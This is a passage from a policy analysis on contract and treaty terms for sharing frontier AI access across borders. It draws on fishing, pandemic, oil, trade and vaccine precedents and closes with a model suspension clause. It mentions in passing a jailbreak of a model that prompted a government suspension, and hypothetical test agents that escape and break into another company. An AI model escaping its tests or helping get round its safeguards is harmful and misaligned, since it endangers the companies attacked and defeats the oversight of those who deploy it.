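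A recipient with too little bargaining power to get anything better could still improve on the convention. It should ask for figures at fixed intervals, with reasons, and for someone with power to review the figures themselves as well as a refusal to produce them. The convention also has two provisions worth adapting:

- Article 62(3) tells the coastal state to consider the need to minimise disruption to countries whose people "have habitually fished in the zone". An AI agreement could protect hospitals and utilities that already depend on a model before it admits new users.
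- Article 69(3) deals with a surplus that is about to disappear. When the coastal state can nearly take the whole catch itself, it must cooperate on fair arrangements that let developing landlocked countries in the region keep fishing. The duty is soft, but it at least stops the access right from ending without any discussion.

### Reserving a fixed share

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) chose a different approach after rich countries bought several times the covid vaccine their populations needed. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. MyJoyOnline reports that the WHO would distribute these according to public health risk and need. *Real-time* means that the WHO's share comes out of production as it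 leaves the factory, without the manufacturer first subtracting what its home government ordered.

The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), a Geneva Graduate Institute publication, lists a fixed percentage from each participating manufacturer among the main requests of developing countries. Article 12 promises only access "targeting 20%", with at least 10% donated and the rest reserved at affordable prices, as quoted in Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The outlet is hostile to the agreement, but the quotation matters more here than the commentary. A manufacturer that donated 10% and reserved somewhat less than another 10% could fairly argue that it had aimed at the target.

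None of this is in force. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex containing the details, which covers sharing pathogens and the products made from them, by May 2026. They ended another round on 13 November without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until then, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026), and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, will not be bound, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*.

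The negotiators have agreed on the percentage but not on who would owe it, because the annex still has to define a "participating manufacturer". KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute behind the delay. Some countries want to keep data on new pathogens in a closed database, open only to users who sign contracts with the WHO that could require them to hand over a share of the resulting products. Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to have quick, easy access to the data, and worry that conditions would slow vaccine development.

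Developing countries have something to trade in that negotiation, because manufacturers need samples and genetic data from wherever an outbreak begins. A country that wants a fixed share of AI capacity also needs something to trade. It might offer data-centre sites with power already connected, or parts that chipmakers cannot easily buy elsewhere. If it has nothing like this to offer, it is asking for a donation, and the provider will probably set the terms.

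An influenza scheme is a little more encouraging. Since 2011 the WHO has signed advance contracts in which manufacturers promise it part of their production in a future pandemic. These contracts show that companies will accept a fixed share in advance, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested them.

For AI, the hard part is defining the total that the percentage applies to. "Twenty percent of inference capacity" lets the provider reclassify chips as training capacity. "Twenty percent of all AI computing power" is harder to evade, but the provider could put its research chips in a separate company or rent them through a partner. The agreement should count every chip the provider or its affiliates control, whether owned or rented, averaged over the month. The recipient will probably have to accept a lower percentage in exchange for this wider definition.

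### Calculating a right from a formula

Oil importers wrote the most exact of these agreements. After the 1973–74 oil embargo, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed on rules for sharing oil in an emergency. Their treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (1974), applies when the group loses at least 7% of its normal supplies. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the group's loss reaches 12%. The amount a country may still use is its permissible consumption.

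If the available oil does not cover everybody's permissible consumption, members make up the shortfall from emergency stocks. Each draws down an amount in proportion to the stocks it has committed to hold. Article 7 then defines each country's right to oil:

supply right = permissible consumption − reserve drawdown obligation.

A country with more oil than its supply right must pass on the excess, and a country with less is entitled to the difference.

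In a hypothetical example, two member countries, A and B, each normally use 100 units a day. A produces 50 and imports 50, while B imports all 100. The stocks each must hold depend on its net imports, so B's commitment is twice A's. A crisis then cuts B's imports to 80 and leaves A's supply unchanged.

| | Country A | Country B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Supply available in the crisis | 100 | 80 | 180 |
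| Permissible consumption after a 7% cut | 93 | 93 | 186 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Supply right | 91 | 89 | 180 |
| Oil to give (−) or receive (+) | −9 | +9 | 0 |

The group has lost 10% of its supply, so the 7% cut applies. That still leaves the group 6 units short. B covers 4 of them from its stocks and A covers 2 from its own. A passes 9 units to B. Both countries end up using 93 units, although the crisis hit only one of them.

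The calculation starts from consumption in an earlier base period, so a country cannot enlarge its right during an emergency by declaring that it needs more. A formula for sharing AI access could avoid arguments about need in the same way. In practice, IEA members have responded to crises mainly by releasing stocks together, and have tested the allocation system more in exercises than in real emergencies. The formula is precise, but its ability to withstand political pressure is less well established.

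The reserve has no direct equivalent in an AI agreement, because nobody can stockpile AI use. The nearest substitute is the chips used for research that can wait. A provider could list in advance the experiments it would pause in a shortage to free their chips for customers. This would count as a drawdown, because the provider could resume the experiments later.

A fixed base period also goes out of date much faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. Rights based on the previous year's use would not reflect growth on that scale. A shorter period, perhaps the previous quarter, would track growth better but be easier to manipulate.

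The IEA's members also had a reason to be strict with themselves that an AI provider lacks. Any of them might need oil in the next crisis, so a country that gave up 9 units was helping to protect its own future supply. Access to frontier models nearly always goes in one direction, from the provider's home state to other countries. For that state to have a similar reason, it would have to receive something else in return, such as chipmaking equipment, under an agreement that applied the same formula to the equipment's supply.

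### Matching the home customers

A parity clause ties foreign users' treatment to that of home customers rather than setting an amount of access. Foreign users therefore benefit from the bargaining power of home customers, whose complaints are harder for a provider to ignore.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) included a version of this for energy. Under Article 605, if Canada restricted oil exports for certain reasons, such as a shortage, it could not reduce the share of its total supply that went to the United States below the share of the previous 36 months. It also could not use the restriction to charge Americans more than Canadians. The United States had the same obligations to Canada, while Mexico negotiated an exemption. Critics in Canada objected that the clause would keep oil going to the United States while Canadians went short. No shortage seems to have tested the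 clause severely before 2020, when the agreement that replaced NAFTA left it out.

In an AI agreement, "the same terms" has to cover at least price, usage limits, model version, safeguards and launch date. Otherwise a provider could offer everyone the same model but allow foreign users only a tenth as many requests per minute.

The agreement also has to specify which home customers set the standard. This would have been simple for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5 in late June, when most American companies had no access either and a provider could have claimed that foreigners already had parity with the average customer. A better clause would compare similar customers, so that a German electricity company could demand the same access as an American one with similar security. It would apply from the day the first private user at home gets the model, since some models may never go on general sale.

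Parity sets no minimum level of access, so it would not have helped with Fable 5 in June. It also does nothing about chips or models that the provider keeps for itself, because a company that serves no one else is treating all outside customers equally.

### Putting home buyers first

Some American lawmakers oppose parity, at least for chips, and want American buyers to come first. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have required companies seeking to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and were not giving foreign buyers better terms. The Senate included the measure in its defence bill that October, but Congress left it out of the final law in December.

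The bill concerned chips and was aimed mostly at China, so it would not have restricted a French hospital's use of an American model. But a legislature could apply the same test to model access. The result would be a stricter residual rule than the one for fish, because a coastal state has to declare as surplus whatever its fleet cannot catch. Under a backlog test, a single unfilled domestic order could block all foreign supply. AI providers have been short of capacity much of the time, and American customers could lengthen the queue by ordering more.

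Supporters can reply that American taxpayers, communities and power grids bear much of the burden of data centres, and that a government has a duty to its own companies first. These are reasons for some home preference, but they do not require an unlimited one. An agreement could reserve a stated part of capacity for the home market and treat all customers alike in allocating the rest, so that foreigners could calculate their share.

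### The rules in a shortage

An example with invented figures shows how much the rules differ. A provider has 100 units of capacity. It uses 40 for its own research and keeps 5 in reserve for surges and breakdowns. Home customers want 35 and foreign customers want 20, so everyone gets what they asked for, whichever rule the agreement contains.

Then the provider loses a data centre, which cuts its capacity to 80, and decides it needs 50 for research. Demand stays the same.

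| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 80 |
| Provider's own research | 40 | 50 |
| Reserve | 5 | 5 |
| Home demand | 35 | 35 |
| Foreign demand | 20 | 20 |
| **Foreign share under the residual rule** | 20 | 0 |
| **Foreign share under a fixed 20%** | 20 | 16 |
| **Foreign share under parity among outside customers** | 20 | about 9 |

Under the residual rule, foreigners get nothing, because research, the reserve and home demand come to 90 and only 80 is available. Home customers are 10 short.

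The fixed share gives foreigners 20% of 80, which is 16. If the provider keeps its 50 for research, only 9 units remain for home customers, who want 35. A government is unlikely to let its own hospitals go short so that foreign ones can have nearly twice as much. A drafter who wants a fixed share to survive a shortage should therefore state that research is cut before home customers are. Research would then fall to 24, with home demand and the foreign share both met in full.

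Under parity, 25 units are left for outside customers after research and the reserve. Those customers asked for 55 in total, so each gets about 45% of what it asked for. Foreign customers get 9.1 units and home customers get 15.9.

The drop in capacity was an accident, but the provider chose the research figure. The next table keeps capacity at 80 and changes only that figure.

| Research figure the provider sets | Residual | Fixed 20% | Parity |
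|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 16 | 16.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 16 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 16 | 9.1 |

Whoever sets the research figure controls how much access foreigners get under the residual rule and under parity. As that figure rises from 20 to 40, each extra unit reduces foreigners' access by a full unit under the residual rule. Under parity, it reduces their access by a little over a third of a unit, because home customers share the loss. Under the fixed share, their access doesn't change, and the provider has to find the unit elsewhere.

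A formula based on past use would also remove the provider's control. In the first period, research, home customers and foreigners together used 95 units. After the loss and the provider's reserve, 75 units remain, so every use, including research, shrinks to 79% of its earlier level. Foreigners get 15.8 units, however much the provider now says it needs for research. NAFTA's proportional rule would give them the same amount if the provider's research counted as domestic use, and 9.1 units if it did not. Two parties could therefore sign the same parity clause and not find out until the first shortage that they expected different amounts.

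The fixed share and the base-period formula look best for a recipient, so the provider will resist them. A reasonable compromise might combine parity with a floor. A floor of 15% of capacity would give foreigners in the example 12 units and leave the provider some freedom to expand its research. The residual rule is worth accepting only when the alternative is no agreement, or when someone other than the provider sets the research figure.

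### Dividing the surplus among recipients

An agreement with several recipients needs a second rule for dividing the foreign share among them. The Law of the Sea lists factors for the coastal state to consider, including the needs of developing countries in the region and the position of states that helped to study the fish stocks, but it doesn't assign them weights. Landlocked states have a right to an "appropriate part" of the surplus on an "equitable basis", which leaves nearly everything to negotiation. Distribution by risk and need, as in the Pandemic Agreement, is more principled, but negotiators have not settled who would measure need.

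Dividing access in proportion to demand is easy to calculate but encourages countries to exaggerate their demand. Suppose three countries share the 16 units from the fixed-share example and want 12, 6 and 2 units. Proportional division gives them 9.6, 4.8 and 1.6. If the largest country now claims to want 20, it gets 11.4, and the others fall to 3.4 and 1.1 although their needs have not changed.

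An equal-shares rule discourages countries from overstating their demand. Each country gets the same amount until its demand is satisfied, and whatever it does not want goes to the rest. The smallest country would get the 2 it wants, the next would get the 6 it wants, and the largest would get the remaining 8. The largest country would gain nothing by claiming 20. The rule disadvantages populous countries, since India's initial share would be the same as Iceland's, but the drafter can instead make shares proportional to population, or to the number of hospitals and utilities a country needs to protect.

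The agreement should also say whether a recipient may pass on access it does not use. Article 72 of the convention forbids landlocked states to transfer their fishing rights to third countries without the consent of the states concerned. A provider would want a similar rule to stop a recipient from reselling access to a gated model to a country under sanctions. Letting approved recipients trade unused time with each other carries less risk, and would help a small country whose need comes in bursts.

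When several providers owe access, someone also has to divide the burden among them. The convention requires states to consider what a landlocked country already gets from its other neighbours, so that no single coastal state carries too much. A similar rule for AI would let a provider supply less to a country that already has guaranteed access to a comparable model. But it could also penalise recipients for arranging a second supplier, which is one of the most sensible precautions they can take. The parties should therefore agree to count only guaranteed access, not ordinary purchases.

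### Who sets the figures

**The provider** has the best information and can act in minutes, but it gains directly from reporting a high research figure and releasing models late abroad. Letting it decide is tolerable under a fixed share, where it reports only its total capacity, but much less so under a residual or parity rule.

**The home state** can demand the provider's records and may know about threats that it cannot disclose, so it is a sensible judge of whether a model is too dangerous to export. It is hardly neutral on how much access there is to share, because home customers vote there or employ people who do. The fishing rules have the same problem, since the state that calculates the surplus benefits from a small one and nobody can overrule the result.

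**A joint committee** gives the recipient a seat and some of the relevant information, but it can deadlock and may be slow. June's 19-day cut-off could have started and ended between two meetings of a quarterly committee like the one Microsoft and G42 set up. Creating such a body can also take years. In September 2026, the countries negotiating the pandemic annex were still discussing who would sit on its advisory group and whom the group would report to, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

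An independent auditor can check confidential records and certify the totals without giving the records to a foreign government. The auditor can confirm that the provider used 50 units for research, but has no special authority to say that it should have used 40. The parties have to set those priorities in the agreement. They should also choose and pay the auditor jointly, since an auditor whom the provider can dismiss has a reason to favor the provider.

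Providers will object, with some justification, that even a certified allotment reveals secrets. In the parity example, a recipient that knew the provider's capacity, reserve and total demand could calculate from its own 9.1 units that research took 50, which competitors would like to know. A fixed share reveals only total capacity, which outsiders can already estimate from the size of data centres. This is another argument for the fixed share that might appeal to the provider.

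The oil agreement divides the work better than any of the other precedents. Governments collect data from oil companies and pass it to the IEA's secretariat, which makes a finding when supplies have fallen far enough to trigger emergency measures. A committee reports on the finding, and the measures then go ahead unless the IEA's governing board votes by special majority within 48 hours to stop or change them. A member that wants to delay therefore has to win votes, whereas under the fishing rules a coastal state can delay by doing nothing.

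An AI agreement could copy that arrangement to set the quantity of access. The parties would write the formula and definitions into the text, the provider would report its figures each month, and the auditor would certify them. The formula would then determine the allotment owed, unless the text required only "best efforts" to supply it. A joint committee could change the formula but would not vote on each month's result. If the figures arrived late, the previous month's allotment would continue, so that the provider gained nothing by withholding them. Checking that the recipient received its allotment is a separate task.

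A formula cannot determine which level of capability to share, because somebody has to judge whether a model is dangerous. The home state will insist on making that judgement, and a recipient would waste its bargaining power by contesting this. The recipient can instead ask for a default date. Approved foreign users would get a model within, say, 30 days of a provider supplying it to private users at home, unless the home state issued a written finding about that model before the deadline. The finding would expire after a fixed time unless the home state renewed it.

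Such a clause would not cover models used only inside the company. A recipient could ask the provider to tell it in confidence if the provider has been using a substantially stronger model internally for more than a few months. The recipient would not get access to that model, but it would know how far behind it was and could judge whether the promised access was still worth what it was giving in return.

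## Limiting discretion when the parties' interests diverge

An agreement can use a formula to set how much access a provider owes in an ordinary month. But a provider or its home state that wants to supply less will look for wording in the agreement that excuses it. The recipient's protection then depends on what counts as an excuse and who decides whether it applies.

### Who gains from giving less

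Leicht sees three dangers in importing AI: getting "gouged", "pinched" and "cut off". Different parties gain from each, so wording that limits one danger may do nothing about another.

A provider can gouge a customer by charging more each year for the same service, or by charging the same price for a weaker one. It gains most from customers who would find it expensive to leave. A weaker service can be hard to spot, because the provider can send some of a ministry's requests to a smaller model or use less computation on each. Competition is the main restraint, and Leicht suggests that importers strengthen it by procuring their own software for connecting models to important applications.

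When a customer gets less volume than it expected, the beneficiaries may be the provider's own researchers, customers at home, or whoever pays most for the chips. Real shortages do happen. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, and it imposed usage limits that frustrated customers.

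The provider's costs give it a reason not to restrict customers' access. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter, nearly half its revenue of $11.6 billion, and has committed to at least $542 billion of future computing and infrastructure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that many of its costs are fixed while its income depends on use. A company in that position loses money if it turns customers away and leaves its chips idle, but it may still gain by using them for a training run that it expects to pay off later.

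When a recipient loses access altogether, the home state usually benefits by denying a capability to an adversary or putting pressure on a government it is in dispute with, while the provider loses sales. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses list nearly every conceivable risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to lose, but it shows that the company and its home state want different things.

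Providers sometimes cut customers off on their own initiative too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operated. Concern for its credibility as a supplier restrains the home state, though the June 2026 directive suggests that a government may risk that credibility quite readily.

A price schedule and a right to successor models deal with most price gouging, and an allotment formula deals with most cases where a provider restricts supply. The wording of the suspension clause matters most when someone wants to end supply, or when a provider presents a chip shortage as a safety problem.

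### From sole discretion to outside approval

**Sole discretion** lets the provider suspend access whenever it likes. The provider can therefore act freely in a real emergency, but the recipient's access depends largely on the provider's goodwill. English judges usually expect a party to use a contractual discretion honestly and rationally, as the Supreme Court held in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), but they seldom apply that rule to an absolute right to terminate.

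A **best efforts** clause requires the provider to try to keep supplying the service. The provider can still stop a dangerous service immediately, but it then faces a dispute over whether it tried hard enough.

A **reasonableness** test compares the provider's decision with what a sensible provider would have done with the same information. It also adds little burden when the decision is made, though a judge reviewing it later will know how the danger turned out and the provider did not. A duty to act reasonably may also give a recipient less flexibility than it expects. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), a customer whose parent company was under US sanctions could not easily pay in dollars and offered euros instead. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner's duty to make reasonable endeavours did not oblige it to accept a form of payment outside the contract. If an export order blocks the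 promised model, "reasonable efforts" may not entitle the recipient to an older model, or to the same model under stricter vetting, so the agreement has to list those substitutes.

**Stated grounds with evidence** for restricting access give the recipient something definite to dispute. The grounds might be theft of the weights, misuse by the recipient, or a flaw in the safeguards above a defined severity. But the list may omit a danger that the provider later faces. For example, few drafters in early 2026 would have thought to include test agents that escape and break into another company. The evidence may also be hard to share, because it may come from an intelligence agency or explain how to perform a jailbreak.

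A duty of **notice and consultation** before suspension helps a recipient when the provider is retiring a model or running short of chips, because it gives the recipient time to move work elsewhere. During an attack, it could be disastrous, because the attacker may be among the users notified and could send as many requests as possible before the deadline.

**Limited and expiring suspension** lets the provider act at once, but only against the functions or users that create the danger, and only until a fixed date. The provider needs to have verified its users and separated its riskier functions beforehand, or it will have to switch off everyone, as Anthropic did in June. If the repair isn't ready by the fixed date, someone has to justify an extension while the work continues.

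**Approval by a third party** protects the recipient best, but it harms the provider most in an emergency because the dangerous service keeps running until the third party decides. The third party also has to see the evidence.

A hypothetical example suggests a compromise. Suppose alarms lead the provider to want to suspend access ten times in a year, only one of the ten dangers is real, and an outsider needs two days to judge each one.

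| Rule | Days the real danger continues | Days of service lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider must approve first | 2 | 0 |
| Provider suspends first, outsider decides within two days | 0 | 18 |
| Provider suspends first, suspension expires after 14 days without review | 0 | 126 |

A two-day wait for approval to suspend access could be intolerable if the model is helping someone attack hospitals, so a provider will rightly refuse a prior approval requirement. Prompt review after a suspension burdens the provider much less and prevents most of the recipient's loss of service. A recipient should therefore bargain harder over the length of a suspension than over permission to start one.

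### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

A supplier has claimed discretion over Anthropic's own access to computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also owns the rival developer xAI. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that the contract did. The software developer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

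The terms quoted from the two companies' securities filings describe a broader right for either party to leave on 90 days' notice, without the harm condition. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis, compares the successive versions.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's registration statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
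| Earliest notice | After the first three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |
| Reason required | None stated | None stated |

Neither side can cancel during the initial months, but after that SpaceX can leave without giving a reason. The harm clause would therefore matter only if it let SpaceX reclaim the chips immediately or during those initial months.

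SpaceX has been fairly open about why it wanted the exit. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He promised a "reasonable off-ramp". Leicht calls this risk getting pinched, and here the supplier announced it in advance. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier computing power was scarce. That scarcity makes the same exit right much more valuable to SpaceX than to Anthropic, which would have to find replacement chips in the same market.

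In November Musk said Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and wanted much more capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Nobody has reported a notice of cancellation. The two companies' interests agree for now, so the exit clause has not yet been needed.

Anthropic has firmer contracts with other suppliers. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, reports that its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless the other side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. In return, Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use. A government that wants a provider to give up discretion over access could offer the same trade by guaranteeing payment for a fixed volume over several years.

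A foreign recipient is also exposed to weaknesses in its provider's supply of computing capacity. If Anthropic promised a ministry twelve months' notice but served it from chips that SpaceX could take back on three months' notice, it might be unable to keep the promise. The agreement should require the provider to back the guaranteed volume with capacity that nobody can withdraw on shorter notice than the recipient receives.

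### "Best reasonable efforts" in a Brussels court

In August 2020 the European Commission ordered 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's covid vaccine on behalf of EU countries. The company promised "Best Reasonable Efforts" to make and deliver them. The contract defined this as the effort expected of "a company of similar size with a similarly-sized infrastructure and similar resources", taking into account the urgent need for a vaccine. AstraZeneca's own opinion of its efforts would therefore not settle whether it had met the obligation.

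The Commission expected all 300 million doses by the end of June 2021. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million in the first quarter and said in March that it would aim for about 100 million by the end of June. It blamed production problems, and its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, had also told the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* that Britain had signed three months before the EU and had first claim on the output of British plants. But the Commission's contract listed British sites among those that would supply the EU.

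The Commission sued in Brussels in April. On 18 June a judge ordered AstraZeneca, as an interim measure, to deliver 50 million doses on a fixed schedule: 15 million by 26 July, 20 million by 23 August and 15 million by 27 September. The company would owe €10 for every dose it failed to deliver on time, several times what the EU was paying per dose, up to a total of €500 million. According to the Commission, the judge found a serious breach because AstraZeneca had not used the British sites for EU orders.

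AstraZeneca also claimed victory. It read the judge's order as requiring a cumulative 80.2 million doses, the 30.2 million delivered by the end of March plus the 50 million in the schedule. It said it had already supplied more than 70 million and so needed to deliver only about 10 million more in three months. The judge had also rejected the Commission's claim to priority over other customers, and accepted that the difficulties of an unprecedented situation had contributed to the delay.

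The parties settled on 3 September. AstraZeneca committed to deliver 135 million more doses by the end of 2021 and the last 65 million by the end of March 2022, with capped rebates if doses were late. Under this schedule, the EU would get its full order about nine months late.

Effort clauses can evidently have some force. The Commission's best argument relied on a list of factories, which let it point to something specific that AstraZeneca could have done. An AI agreement should likewise list the data centres that will serve the recipient. It should also state whose orders come first, since the Commission lost that point. A bigger worry is that courts may act too slowly. AstraZeneca disclosed the shortfall in January and the court issued its order in June. In that time, an AI provider might have replaced the model in dispute.

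The EU was also a home state. In March 2021, Italy blocked the export of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia under a scheme the EU had created that January, and the Commission did not object. The EU insisted on a firm obligation as a buyer but kept discretion over its own exports.

### Security exceptions

A security exception releases a state from a duty when its national security is at stake. The most influential model is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. It allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or supplies for military establishments, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

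Article XIV bis of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) repeats the formula with small changes. It probably fits a model that runs in the provider's data centre more closely. It also requires a state to inform the other members, as fully as possible, when it invokes the exception and when the measure ends. A new access treaty would contain either exception only if its drafters included it, but governments tend to copy familiar wording.

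The other party's ability to challenge a refusal depends largely on how much the words "which it considers" leave to the state invoking the clause. If that state decides everything, including whether there is an emergency, the clause is self-judging, and the other party can do little except object.

A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on the question for the first time in April 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel could not examine its decision. The panel divided the clause into parts:

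- It decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations. It described this as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. Political or economic differences alone would not be enough.
- It left Russia to define its essential security interests, provided that it did so in good faith. The further an emergency was from war, the more precisely a state would have to explain the interest at stake.
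- It left Russia to judge necessity, as long as the measures were not implausible as protection for those interests.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the definition of an emergency. A government can also fail the plausibility test, as Saudi Arabia did in part in 2020. A later panel accepted its security defence for some measures against a Qatari broadcaster, but found no plausible link between security and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate television service.

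The US government argued in the Russian case, and still maintains, that Article XXI is self-judging and that panels have no authority to review its use. In December 2022 panels held that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not respond to an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked appointments, so the rulings never took effect.

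The June directive would have been open to some challenge under the Russian panel's test, because a jailbreak is not obviously an emergency in international relations. The US could have relied instead on the category covering military supply, since the commerce secretary's stated worry was foreign military intelligence. That argument would be plausible for a model sold to an army, but much less so for one sold to a German bank. However, the Russian panel took about two years to report, so the directive, which lasted 19 days, would probably have ended long before a similar panel ruled on it.

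### Would a home state accept less?

American treaty practice suggests that the United States would not accept limits on its discretion to invoke a security exception. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement keeps the words "it considers necessary" and omits the list of situations in which a party may invoke the exception. A footnote to the US trade agreement with Peru goes further, requiring a tribunal to find that the exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Frontier models give a government additional reasons to insist on such wording. It cannot predict what the next model will be able to do, its evidence may be secret, and a mistake could give an enemy a powerful cyber weapon. Most officials would also be reluctant to tell Congress that a foreign arbitrator had ordered them to restore access.

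The US has, however, accepted a reviewable security exception before. Its 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua exempted measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, without the words "it considers". In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on the absence of those words to review American conduct, and found that a trade embargo on Nicaragua had not been necessary. The US had refused to take part in that stage of the case and rejected the judgment, which may explain why later American negotiators have preferred to include "it considers".

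Competition could lead a home state to accept a narrower security exception. If buyers began to choose Chinese open-weight models because nobody can switch them off, a narrower exception would help sell American ones. A state that depends on its recipients, perhaps for chipmaking equipment, would also have reason to want limits on everyone's security claims, including its own. Neither pressure was strong enough to produce such a clause in the access deals of 2025 and 2026.

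A home state will probably keep the final word on whether a danger exists, but it may accept procedural duties, which can be more valuable than they appear. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), France had withheld a criminal file under a treaty that let it refuse whenever it considered its essential interests at risk. The International Court of Justice did not overturn the refusal, but held that France had broken a separate article of the treaty requiring it to give reasons. A recipient that cannot get a reviewable exception should therefore ask for separate duties to give written reasons, to name the models and users affected, and to renew the decision at short intervals. The agreement should state that these duties continue when a party invokes the exception, because otherwise the exception may release the state from them too.

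### A model suspension clause

The following clause is for an agreement between the provider, the recipient and the home state. The "Reviewer" is a standing panel of three people with technical knowledge and security clearance, whom the parties choose when they sign.

> 1. The Provider may suspend access to a Model only if it has evidence that continued access creates a serious risk of death, major damage to essential services, or theft of the Model's weights. A risk that publicly available models already create to the same degree does not count.
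> 2. The Home State may require a suspension only on the same grounds. A request or threat to the Provider counts as a requirement. Neither party may suspend access because of a dispute about trade, tax, regulation or foreign policy.
> 3. A suspension must cover only the functions and users that create the risk. It must treat the Recipient no worse than users in the Home State who create the same risk.
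> 4. The suspending party may act at once. It must send the Recipient written reasons within 24 hours and send the Reviewer its evidence within 72 hours.
> 5. During the suspension, the Provider must supply the agreed volume of use on its most capable unaffected Model.
> 6. The suspension ends after 72 hours if the Reviewer has received no evidence, and otherwise after 14 days. The Reviewer may end it sooner, or extend it by up to 14 days at a time if the risk remains and no narrower measure would be enough. No party may suspend access again on the same facts.

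The home state would resist review more than any other term. If the home state refuses it, the recipient could instead let a named minister extend the suspension every 14 days by signing a new written finding, and keep the other terms.

If the clause had been in force on 12 June, when the US government acted on the reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the government could still have required a suspension that evening without warning. It would have had to give its foreign partners written reasons by the next evening and give the Reviewer its evidence by 15 June. In the meantime, recipients would have had the agreed volume of access to Claude Opus 4.8.

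If the Reviewer had believed Anthropic's tests of weaker models, the risk would not have counted and the suspension would have ended early. A more cautious Reviewer might have allowed the full 14 days, but could have extended the suspension beyond 26 June only by finding that Anthropic's new classifier was not enough. Fable 5 actually returned on 1 July.

The clause would have mattered more for Mythos 5. Listed American organisations regained access to that model on 26 June. Under the clause, an Italian utility could have demanded access the same day if it had a right to the model under the agreement and had passed the same security checks as an American utility.

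A worse jailbreak would make the clause harder for the provider to comply with. If criminals were already using the model to shut down hospitals, the provider could stop the affected functions within minutes, but it would have to document its evidence while its best engineers were repairing the model. It would also need spare chips to serve everyone on the older model. Given these demands, a provider could reasonably ask for a lower guaranteed volume during the first day or two.

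Suppose the home state puts a tariff on the recipient's cars, the recipient responds with a tax on digital services, and the home state orders the provider to stop serving the recipient's ministries. If the home state gives the tax as its reason, it breaches the agreement immediately. It will more likely say that the recipient has become a security risk. It then has to produce evidence that continued access to the model is dangerous, and the trade dispute provides none, so the suspension would end after 72 hours. Under a self-judging exception, the same order could last as long as the dispute, and the recipient could argue only that the home state had acted in bad faith.

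Instead of issuing a formal order, the home state might quietly ask the provider to hold back its next model for further testing, much as the White House did with Britain's AI Security Institute in September. The clause treats such a request as a suspension, but that helps the recipient only if it knows about the request. The agreement should therefore require the provider to tell the recipient within a day when any government asks it to withhold a model, and bar the home state from forbidding that disclosure.

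## Checking the recipient's safeguards and the provider's delivery

A suspension clause that requires evidence works only if someone has been collecting that evidence. The provider needs to know what the recipient's users are doing with the model, and the recipient needs to know which model the provider is supplying to those users. Both have confidential information to protect, so each would like to see more of the other's records than it is willing to share of its own.

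### Misuse by approved users

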